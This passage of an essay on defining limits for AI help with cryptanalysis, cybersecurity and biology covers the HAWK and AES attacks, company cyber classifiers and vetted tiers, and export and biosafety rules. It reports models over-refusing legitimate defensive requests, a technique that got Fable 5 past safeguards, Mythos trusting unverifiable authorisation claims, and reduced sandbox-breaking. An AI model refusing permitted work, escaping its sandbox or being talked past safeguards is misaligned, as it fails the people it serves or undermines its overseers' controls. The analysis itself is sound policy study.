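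The AES attack cost roughly $100,000, about as much as the HAWK attack. The table shows the change in the work an attacker must do. The HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 figures come from Straznickas and Weis, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The HAWK and AES figures use different units, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Target | Earlier attack | New attack | Can anyone run it? |
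|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a weakened test version | 2^64 | 2^38 | Yes, in a few hours on one server |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | No |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^99 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | No |

Anthropic announced that the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. The paper's estimates for the two larger sizes are lower, at 28% of the bits for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. These losses were still enough to end HAWK's candidacy. Longer keys would restore the lost security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. NIST still listed it as a candidate on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reported that its designers had withdrawn it by August 3.

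### By purpose

People have an immediate purpose, such as finding an attack, and a further purpose, such as making a cipher safer or robbing a bank. The immediate purpose is often easy to see. In the edited record of Mythos's reasoning that Anthropic (2026) released with the AES paper, the model was instructed to invent a new family of attacks against 6-round AES, which is clearly code-breaking rather than pure algebra. But a rule based on immediate purpose would have covered this test, which harmed no one, along with most of what cryptographers do to check their own designs.

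A rule based on what the user plans to do with the result would exempt people testing a cipher, but a forger can copy a tester's instructions word for word. A forger could also avoid mentioning the cipher and ask only for the shortest vector in a particular lattice.

Neither version would have caught LLL. Its inventors wanted to factor polynomials, and they would have said so truthfully on any form.

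### By consequence

The last option is to judge a piece of work by the damage it could do. Anthropic seems to have done this in the autumn of 2026, when it published its lattice papers but withheld its findings about cryptography that is already in use.

The most prominent lattice result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the number of steps an attack needs grows as the lattice gets larger. Such a result can be important in theory but useless in practice. In an invented example, an old attack needs 2^n steps, where n is the size of the lattice, and a new one needs 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one 2^1280, so nobody would use the new one. At n = 4,096, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one only 2^2880.

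NIST's two main lattice standards keep n at 256 and gain strength in another way. CIRG estimated that breaking their smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether the improved attack will work against the standards.

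To reach its estimate, CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack. Judging the consequences therefore required more cryptanalysis, of a kind that a strict limit on commercial users might have blocked.

A consequence test can also cover work that turns out to be wrong. In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft describing a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. fprox explained in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that such an algorithm would have broken some lattice-based schemes. The draft became public on August 6, and by August 15 Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had a computer-checked proof that the number of operations the algorithm needs grows exponentially after all, according to Bernstein (2026). A rule based on apparent consequences would have kept the draft secret, and the error might have gone unnoticed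 for longer.

The test would have missed Kani's theorem, since nobody in 1997 could have foreseen SIKE. Experts also make wrong predictions over much shorter periods. As Straznickas and Weis point out, NIST's last status report on HAWK said that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the number systems HAWK uses. Mythos then found a symmetry that those techniques had not exploited.

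### Sorting the cases beforehand

Applied literally, the five definitions would cover the following work. The last column reflects what experts could tell when the work was finished.

| Work | Subject: number theory or lattices | Target: a cipher in use | Output: a working attack | Purpose: finding an attack | Consequence: a threat to systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL, 1982 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
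| Kani's theorem, 1997 | Probably | No | No | No | No |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Attack on HAWK, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attack on 7-round AES, 2026 | No | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's published lattice papers, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably | Not so far |
| Withheld findings, 2026 | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Yes |

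Target and consequence come closest to stopping only the withheld findings, but nobody could have filled in the last row before the research was done. The rule that fits all these cases applies to findings. Researchers may investigate, but they must hold back and report any result that seems to greatly reduce the work needed to break a system in use.

Anthropic roughly followed this rule. It told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publication, and showed the lattice papers to several members of CIRG two weeks before their release. It reported the withheld findings to the government.

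Such a rule has two serious gaps. It allows the dangerous result to be produced, and a spy can then steal it. It also depends on the finder being honest, and a customer who uses a commercial model to break a cipher will not report the result. Enforcing limits on customers therefore still requires a way to recognise the work in progress.

### The argument from unforeseeable use

These cases support a general argument against writing any such rule in advance:

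1. Attacks can come from general theorems.
2. People often see how a theorem helps an attacker only afterwards.
3. A rule written in advance must therefore cover too much or too little.

LLL, Kani's theorem and the 3-SAT result all support the claim that general theorems can lead to attacks, but they don't establish how often this happens. Many attacks come from work more obviously related to code-breaking. The AES result extends papers from 2008, 2010 and 2013 that were all openly about breaking ciphers. The HAWK attack relied on a theorem from a paper with HAWK in its title. A rule aimed at research openly about code-breaking would have covered much of the work behind both results.

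The delay before anyone notices a use also varies, from 25 years for Kani's theorem to about a year for LLL and at most five weeks for the 3-SAT result. Uses for the 3-SAT result were easier to find because computer scientists already knew many reductions, which are recipes for rewriting one problem as another. A fast method for 3-SAT automatically speeds up every problem with a suitable reduction to it. However, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses several problems for which its authors knew of no suitable reduction, most of them requiring a connected solution.

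AI could shorten the delay. Before publishing a theorem, a company could ask a model to search for encryption schemes that the theorem weakens. But this search is itself cryptanalysis. A company that has paused such work and still publishes mathematics, as OpenAI did when it released more than 300 results in October, is less likely to notice a dangerous result before outsiders do.

The conclusion follows only for a rule that fixes its definition once and applies it before the work begins. Officials can revise a list of ciphers, and a duty to report findings applies after the discovery. Even a fixed rule can misclassify some work and still be useful, depending on how large the errors are. A speed limit forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but few people think it is useless. A ban on number theory would stop a great deal of harmless work for each attack it prevented.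 A ban on attacking listed ciphers with less than a stated amount of computation would stop far less harmless work, but it would miss a result like Kani's.

### Whether mathematics can be regulated

Some critics think the NSA's proposals would fail under any definition. Geo News quoted the cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian as saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He argued that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew the opposite lesson from the pauses, writing that "it turns out that we can regulate math". Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, arguing that governments had regulated math for decades and citing "illegal numbers", which can be unlawful to possess or share.

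The best-known illegal number is a weak precedent. In 2007 the body that licensed copy protection for high-definition discs sent legal notices to websites that had posted one of its decryption keys, and internet users responded by posting the key so widely that it became famous. Mowshowitz claims only that governments can, in practice, "largely ban this style of math", which is less than a monopoly. The pauses support this claim where a few companies own the most capable models and employ the people who run them. A manager can halt a project without a good definition, so the pauses do not show that anyone has found one.

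Laws often work without exact definitions. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and patent examiners decide whether an invention was obvious, though no statute lists every careful act or obvious idea. These standards work because someone judges each case on its facts and usually publishes the reasons, so others learn roughly where the line is. Outsiders would learn nothing from secret rulings on cryptography. The old munitions rules were also vague and mainly deterred people who wanted to obey the law.

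Targeted cryptanalysis, the central case, is usually easy to recognise, which reduces the harm a vague standard would do. In the AES project, researchers named the cipher in their instructions and asked for an attack. In a CryptanalysisBench task, the model is given a cipher's source code and has to win a security game. But the researchers in these examples had no reason to hide what they were doing. A company can therefore reasonably rely on recognising such requests when it supervises its own staff, but much less so when it screens the public.

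In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected that AI companies harm mathematics by using its famous problems as benchmarks. They were concerned about mathematical understanding rather than security.

### Attacking in order to defend

Even a clear ban might be a mistake if defenders need the forbidden work. Anthropic and OpenAI made this argument briefly in their joint statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes it at greater length. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

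Cryptographers trust a scheme because attacks on it have failed, but those failures are little evidence of security if the attackers were weaker than those the scheme will eventually face. HAWK's expert reviewers missed the flaw that Mythos found. If criminals and foreign governments will have models this capable, defenders need to test their schemes with equally capable models first.

Altman accepts much of this but sees it as a reason for the government to decide how the work proceeds. On the podcast that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that designing a resistant algorithm includes finding the attacks on it, and that those attacks can probably be used against older algorithms too. Goldwasser welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and supports caution about disclosing dangerous findings, but she objects to slowing the research itself.

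How much a defender gains from learning of an attack depends on what the defender can do about it. The NSA has already told operators of national security systems to replace their older public-key encryption. Another weakness in RSA might change which systems they replace first, but the advice would stay the same. A weakness in the post-quantum standards would matter much more, because the internet is moving to them. A ban on all AI cryptanalysis would prevent AI from being used to test these new schemes just as people come to depend on them.

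Restricting this work would also stop researchers from finding evidence that a system resists attack. Some of Anthropic's lattice results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less structure to exploit. CIRG asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how much effort they had spent on each, which requires the companies to keep testing those systems.

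One compromise would be to allow attacks on proposed schemes and post-quantum standards while restricting attacks on systems due for replacement. This runs into the difficulty Altman described. Sometimes an attack on one group does not work on the other. According to the joint statement, the post-quantum standards do not share the newly found weaknesses, and the HAWK attack does not work even on Falcon, a related lattice scheme. But in 1996 Don Coppersmith used LLL, a lattice method, to attack RSA set up in certain careless ways. Researchers testing a new lattice scheme could likewise find a method that works on the old systems, and they would need to know in advance whom to tell and how to keep it secret.

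## Cybersecurity help: telling attack from defence

In most break-ins, the attacker finds a mistake in a program or steals a password and doesn't need to break any encryption. Security researchers have argued for decades about who should be told of such mistakes and when, so the rules on cybersecurity help are older and more detailed than anything the NSA has proposed for cryptanalysis. But a similar difficulty arises, because people who test a computer system's security do much of the same work as people who attack it.

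### From flaw to fix

Suppose a shop lets customers download their invoices from a web address that ends in the invoice number. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 gets someone else's invoice, because the program never checks who is asking. Security workers call such a mistake a vulnerability.

A tester might find the flaw by reading the program's code or by trying odd inputs. She then proves that it matters by downloading an invoice that isn't hers. This demonstration is called a proof of concept, and any method of using a flaw is called an exploit. The shop's programmers fix the flaw by adding the missing check and releasing a corrected version, or patch. The tester then runs the proof of concept again with some variations, because programmers sometimes block the exact request in the report but still allow similar ones.

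A thief also has to find the flaw and prove that it can be exploited. He may test the fix too, in case the programmers missed something. Even the patch can help him, because comparing the old and new versions shows where the flaw was, and many users take weeks to install an update. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The thief's work differs from the tester's only after these steps, when she writes her report and he downloads every invoice and hides the evidence.

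A request for help with a step that attackers and defenders share reveals little about the person making it, as with the designer of a signature scheme and the forger. SQ Magazine gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or an exploit. Only the tester has the shop's permission, and she could paste in her contract as proof, but the thief could paste in a forged one.

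A long session gives a company more evidence than a single question, because an attacker who keeps using the model will eventually ask for something that a security tester would not. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers toward long agentic tasks. But a careful attacker can stop using the model once he has the exploit and carry out the rest of the attack without it.

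### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic has one set of rules for what users may do, which depends on permission, and another for what its classifiers block. Its *Usage Policy* forbids users to "discover or exploit vulnerabilities" in computer systems "without authorization of the system owner". It exempts research on systems the user owns or operates, work the owner has authorised, and work within a bug bounty scheme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The company announced a section on computer and network attacks only in 2025, explaining that its models had become better at acting on their own (Anthropic, 2025).

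A classifier cannot see permission, so the second set of rules sorts requests by task. Anthropic published four categories after restoring Fable 5, which it had withdrawn in June 2026 under a government order:

- Prohibited use includes ransomware, other malware and techniques for evading security software. Anthropic's reason is that these offer far more to attackers than to defenders.
- High-risk dual use includes "Hacking, penetration testing, red teaming, and bug bounties", as well as "Exploit development and weaponization". A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker. The category also covers finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find.
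- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and "Vulnerability identification that other models or tools can already do".
- Benign use includes secure coding, fixing known flaws, "Malware reverse engineering" and "Certifications and education".

Fable, the version of Claude open to everyone, blocks the prohibited and high-risk categories, along with a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin. Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk tasks are part of a security professional's daily work, and that their legitimacy depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Fable's classifiers cannot determine either, so they block both legitimate and illegitimate requests. The two sets of rules therefore conflict on bug bounties, which the *Usage Policy* permits and the classifiers are meant to block.

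The rule about other models' abilities was hard to apply because a classifier would have to judge how difficult a flaw was to find before anyone had found it, and the answer would change with every competitor's release. In September, Anthropic adopted a simpler test for Fable 5.1. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but it blocks searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software reaches customers. Anthropic reasons that searching binaries is "more commonly an offensive technique".

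A classifier can usually tell source code from a binary easily, which makes this one of the clearest distinctions in any of the rules. It is also reasonable to guess that a user with the source code is a defender, because normally only the company that owns a program has its source code. That guess fails for open-source software, which attackers can read as easily as anyone, and for a hospital that wants to check a device it bought but lacks the source code.

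Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives vetted users more cybersecurity help, in tiers. Defense Access covers malware analysis and "vulnerability triage and validation", and Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and "any request with stated malicious intent", though the last rule will catch only users who disclose their intent.

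OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy covers intent and scope as well as permission. It prohibits dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A tester hired to check the shop's invoices would break this rule by also reading the staff's email. OpenAI's standard safeguards allow secure code review and patching. Its vetted programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for work such as malware analysis and patch validation, and a Red tier for "advanced, authorized security assessments". Blue members get fewer refusals on some older models, but on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, they face the same safeguards as the public unless their organisation also has Red access.

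Google's public wording is much less detailed. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans content that facilitates malware, phishing or the disruption of other people's services. It has no separate category for exploits and does not mention the system owner's permission. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals.

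The table compares the two companies that publish detailed tiers. The OpenAI entries on exploits come from examples in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which predates Daybreak's current tiers.

| Task | Claude Fable, open to all | Claude, vetted users | OpenAI, standard safeguards | OpenAI, vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in source code | Allowed since Fable 5.1 | Allowed | Code review allowed | Allowed |
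| Looking for flaws in a compiled program | Blocked in Fable 5.1 | Not named in the tier descriptions | Not named | Reverse engineering of binaries allowed |
| Writing an exploit for a known flaw | Blocked | Red Team Access | Declined | Allowed |
| Attacking a live system with permission | Blocked | Red Team Access | Not named | Highest tier only |
| Fixing a known flaw | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

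For public users, the main distinction both companies make is between understanding a flaw and exploiting it. Google's wording does not separate these steps, so a user cannot tell from it whether Gemini should write a proof of concept.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5.1, a small detector screened all traffic by reading the model's internal activity and passed anything related to cybersecurity to a classifier, which could block the exchange. When it did, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead on most of Anthropic's products.

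A blocked user therefore often gets a worse answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired so consistently during cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit generation and hands them to Opus 4.8. The older model has its own safeguards, so it may also block the request.

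Anthropic's tests give some support for drawing the line at exploitation. In one test, models received about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and had to find a flaw and exploit it without hints. Mythos 5.1 made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, a less capable model, did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In another test, the models started from known crashes in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 in 131. Mythos 5.1's advantage was mostly in exploiting flaws, so blocking that step removed most of the extra help it would have given an attacker.

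The November results for Mythos 5.2 weakened this argument. Pogorelec reported that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results in scans of Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. If the strongest models are now also much better at finding flaws, letting people use them freely to search source code helps attackers more than it did in September.

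Anthropic also sells some of Mythos's ability through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest patches but doesn't let the customer steer it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or an alert. This is probably right, because the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. But a patch for someone else's open-source code still reveals the flaw, and a skilled attacker can use it to develop an exploit.

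### Four hard cases

OpenAI has published an example of how its models respond to a request for a proof-of-concept exploit. In December 2025 the makers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, disclosed and patched a serious vulnerability. OpenAI gave its models links to the public notices and asked for a working exploit with documentation. Standard GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model wrote the exploit for a vetted user, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. OpenAI then asked the models to test the exploit on a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the vetted user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group of users, wrote a program for attacking live targets and reported using it to break into a local test service.

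Neither prompt mentioned permission or said who owned the web address. The access level, not the text, determined the answer. Anthropic's wording is harder to apply to the same request, because it classes questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign and exploit development as high-risk. Its vetted tiers also overlap. Someone who writes an exploit to check that a patch works is doing both "validation", which Defense Access covers, and exploit development, which requires Red Team Access.

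The argument for blocking such requests is that many computers remain unpatched and a model can write the exploit in minutes. But a block by one company achieves little if other companies' models will write the same exploit. Anthropic investigated a technique that had led Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. But this was only one flaw, and Mythos's lead in the Firefox test suggests that weaker models would fail to exploit many harder ones.

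A student's practice exercise is difficult for a different reason. Teachers set up machines with deliberate flaws and ask students to break in. The operator has given permission, so Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the work, and "Certifications and education" is a benign category. But a student who asks for help will probably paste in a network address and a list of running programs, then ask how to break in. This looks exactly like hacking, which Fable blocks. Vetting may not help either, because both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organisations. OpenAI also requires individual applicants to be at least 18, which excludes most school pupils. The wording of Google's exception for educational purposes fits the student best, but the exception does not guarantee an answer.

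The written policies most clearly permit people to test their own networks. Anthropic exempts systems "you own or operate", and OpenAI's wording is almost identical. Fable will help these people configure a firewall but blocks their attempts to break through it. The *Usage Policy* notes that a block does not by itself mean the user has violated the policy. A large company can apply for Red Team Access, and a small one can hire a testing firm that has it. Someone checking a home router has neither option in practice and must use a weaker model.

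Abandoned software exposes a gap in the idea of authorisation. Suppose a factory still depends on a control program whose maker went bankrupt ten years ago. An engineer there wants to find the program's flaws so she can shield it from the internet. The factory operates the system, so the *Usage Policy* probably permits the search. But she has only the compiled program, and Fable 5.1 blocks vulnerability discovery in binaries. It would be less likely to block her work if the program were malware, since Anthropic counts malware reverse engineering as benign. Searching an abandoned open-source program would be easier still, because anyone may search its source code.

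If the engineer finds a serious flaw, there is no vendor to fix it. Other factories can protect themselves only if they hear about it, and a public warning would also reach attackers. None of the companies' wordings covers this case. An Anthropic or OpenAI reviewer could make a sensible decision with enough facts, but a classifier would have only the request to find holes in an industrial control program.

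### How often models refuse defenders

The most direct evidence comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell et al., 2026). It tested models on 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend a network against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis.

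These rates are striking because both tasks are plainly defensive, and every company lists hardening, under some name, as acceptable work. The result suggests that the models reacted to words that attackers also use. It is weaker evidence of how often professionals would be refused in 2026, because students in a competition write hurried requests and companies replace their models every few months. The study also measured refusals by the models themselves, whereas many of Fable's blocks come from separate classifiers.

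Campbell and colleagues also found that models were more likely to refuse when told the work was authorised. This would frustrate an honest defender, but the models may have had some reason for suspicion, since criminals also claim to have permission. Models are sometimes too trusting instead. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Because a model cannot check such claims, training it to believe them helps liars, while training it to distrust them makes it more likely to refuse defenders who say truthfully that they have permission.

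*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in LLMs* (2026) proposes that models judge a request by what the answer would contribute and ignore the user's stated intent. Its five criteria include how much the answer would help an attack, how technically complex it is, and how often legitimate users need it. These criteria would help with requests about hardening, where the benefit to attackers is small, but not much with requests for a proof of concept, which can score high on both offensive risk and defensive benefit.

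To test how Fable 5.1 handles defensive work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, used another model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many its classifiers would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Real traffic is a better guide to everyday work than a student competition, but Anthropic's own policy determined what counted as defensive, so the test cannot show whether that policy is too narrow. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that even people doing routine security tasks "should expect high fallback rates".

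The companies have responded to complaints mainly by changing their products. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had refused dual-use questions from some of its security partners. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model for users in its highest vetted tier, which helped the partners but not defenders without approval. Anthropic also narrowed what it blocks for the public. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic said its safeguards remained as robust. That figure covers all blocks, not just mistaken ones, so it can't be used to work out how many defenders Fable 5.2 still turns away.

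### The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software

Governments faced the same drafting problem when they tried to control the trade in commercial spyware. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 states in 2013, coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, and each writes the agreed list into its own law. Researchers had found FinFisher, a British-German surveillance program, being used against political activists, and in December 2013 the members added controls on "intrusion software".

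To meet the definition, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that confines a program to a small part of the computer. It must also extract data, change data, or alter a program's normal path to run instructions supplied from outside.

This describes a technique and leaves out permission. It would miss the invoice thief, who doesn't evade antivirus software or escape a sandbox. It would also cover many proofs of concept for browser flaws, which are meant to show that an attacker can get out of the sandbox. Sergey Bratus and colleagues argued in 2014 that altering a program's execution path is an ordinary technique that defensive products also use.

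The members controlled the products used to generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, so the rules did not cover people who crossed a border with an infected laptop. "Technology" in export law includes technical information, so a detailed account of how to exploit a flaw might need a licence, even if a researcher was sending it to the company that had to fix the flaw.

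In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The department proposed to deny most applications for products that included exploits for unknown flaws. Officials said the rule would control information about turning a flaw into a reliable exploit, but not information about the flaw itself. Fable's classifiers make nearly the same distinction. But a good bug report often includes an exploit, because a vendor may ignore a flaw that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

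The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google called the draft dangerously broad and said it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences to continue its security research. Its researchers worked in many countries, and talking to a foreign colleague could count as an export, as it had under the munitions rules. In 2015, HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, because Japan's version of the controls was legally complex.

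The department never adopted the draft, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. The disclosure exemption covers reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them. The incident response exemption covers sharing necessary information about an attack with the people in charge of the response. The members also exempted ordinary software updates and narrowed the description of the controlled tools.

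These repairs solved the worst problem by letting a researcher send a complete exploit to a foreign vendor without first asking a lawyer whether it counted as information about a flaw or about an attack. The repaired rules depended on where the information was going and why, rather than on a description of a harmless exploit.

The exemptions did not cover every legitimate exchange. Two researchers comparing notes may not be responsible for fixing anything, and a teacher of exploit writing is not either. The engineer with the abandoned control program would have to find a coordinator, such as a national emergency response team, to qualify. Publishing can be legally simpler than telling one colleague, because American export rules generally do not apply to published information.

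The American rule that finally took effect in March 2022 also relies on facts about the user. Companies may export most of the controlled items to most countries without a licence, but they face limits on sales to many foreign governments. Microsoft objected that firms would have to find out whether their foreign collaborators were acting for a government, but the department kept the limits. The exemption also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator. Anthropic and OpenAI use much the same test in their written policies.

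A better definition would not have settled who deserved a licence either. Italy licensed exports by Hacking Team, a spyware company whose customers included repressive governments. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its list, licensed NSO Group, the maker of the spyware Pegasus. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist by name.

An AI company would find the disclosure exemption hard to copy. A researcher who reports a bug to a vendor knows who will receive the report and can be fairly sure that the vendor wants to fix its product. When a chatbot writes an exploit, the company knows only which account asked for it, and the user can send the exploit to anyone.

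## Biological help: restricting by list, by experiment and by data

A user who gets advice about a dangerous microbe from a chatbot still has to obtain the microbe and keep it alive, usually in a laboratory, whereas a user who gets an exploit can run it right away. Governments have therefore been able to regulate organisms and experiments as well as information, and have done so for decades. Developers of AI models trained on genetic data have added the method of leaving some of that data out of training.

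### Lists of organisms

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection and received three vials. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud for making false statements in the order. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of the most dangerous organisms and toxins. It extended the rules to possession in 2002, after mailed anthrax had killed five people. The resulting Select Agent list has roughly 60 entries. A laboratory must register before holding any of the listed agents, and staff who handle them need federal security checks.

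Such a list is easy to apply because no one has to judge anyone's intentions. A manager can compare it with the contents of a freezer, and an inspector can test a vial.

But a list can include only what officials already know about. The virus that causes COVID-19 was on no list in January 2020. Officials never added the natural virus, which was sensible because thousands of laboratories needed to study it. In 2021 they added certain laboratory-made hybrids of it and the 2003 SARS virus. The new entry described a kind of modification, so the list began to turn into a rule about experiments.

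AI can widen this gap. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with sequences from organisms and toxins of concern. Microsoft researchers found that AI design tools could alter proteins of concern enough for the screening software to miss them. They helped the software's makers patch it before publishing the work in *Science* in 2025, and withheld the most sensitive data and software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, shares this material through tiered access.

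### Lists of experiments

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile for pest control reported that their modified mousepox virus had unexpectedly killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people and was not on the Select Agent list, but the result raised the worry that someone could make a human virus more dangerous in a similar way.

A committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the biologist Gerald Fink, proposed in 2004 that experts should review seven kinds of experiment before they went ahead. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it evade detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

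The government adopted a similar set of seven outcomes in 2012, after two teams made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. The policy applied only to research with 15 named agents and toxins, so researchers working with anything else did not have to consider the outcomes. A 2024 policy covered many more organisms and added stricter review for work that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous.

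The 2024 policy was hardly tried. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners interpreted it, wrote that the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it. According to Reason (2025), the policy would still have let funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health decide which of the experiments they funded needed the tougher review.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and defined "dangerous gain-of-function research", the kind that gives a pathogen harmful new properties. The replacement came more than ten months late, as the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Under its definition, research is dangerous if it meets both of these conditions:

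- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These are more harmful effects, weaker immunity or vaccines, resistance to treatment or detection, greater stability or spread, a changed range of hosts, a more susceptible host population, and the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent.
- It "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

The seven outcomes are almost the same as in 2012. The main changes are to the organisms covered and the penalty. Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that a judgement about potential consequences has replaced a limited list of pathogens. Work that meets the definition now loses all federal funding, whereas earlier policies generally required review.

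The new policy covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. Read literally, this includes bread mould and viruses that infect only bacteria. The policy therefore relies mostly on its second condition to narrow its scope, but it defines significant negative consequences as "a substantially negative outcome" or "substantially negative effects", which is nearly circular. Its examples, which include a surge in hospital admissions and losses in agricultural trade, are more helpful.

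The likelihood of a bad outcome is just as hard to specify. Research with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes is banned, while research that "could potentially" produce one may go ahead if an independent panel finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that its modified virus will spread more easily. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, and 5% probably qualifies. But the policy does not define "substantial", so the team can't tell whether to apply for review or abandon the project. A footnote adds that possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm, so two experiments with the same risk could be classified differently because one is more useful.

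Researchers have good reason to be cautious. They face no penalty for needlessly dropping a safe experiment, but an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years.

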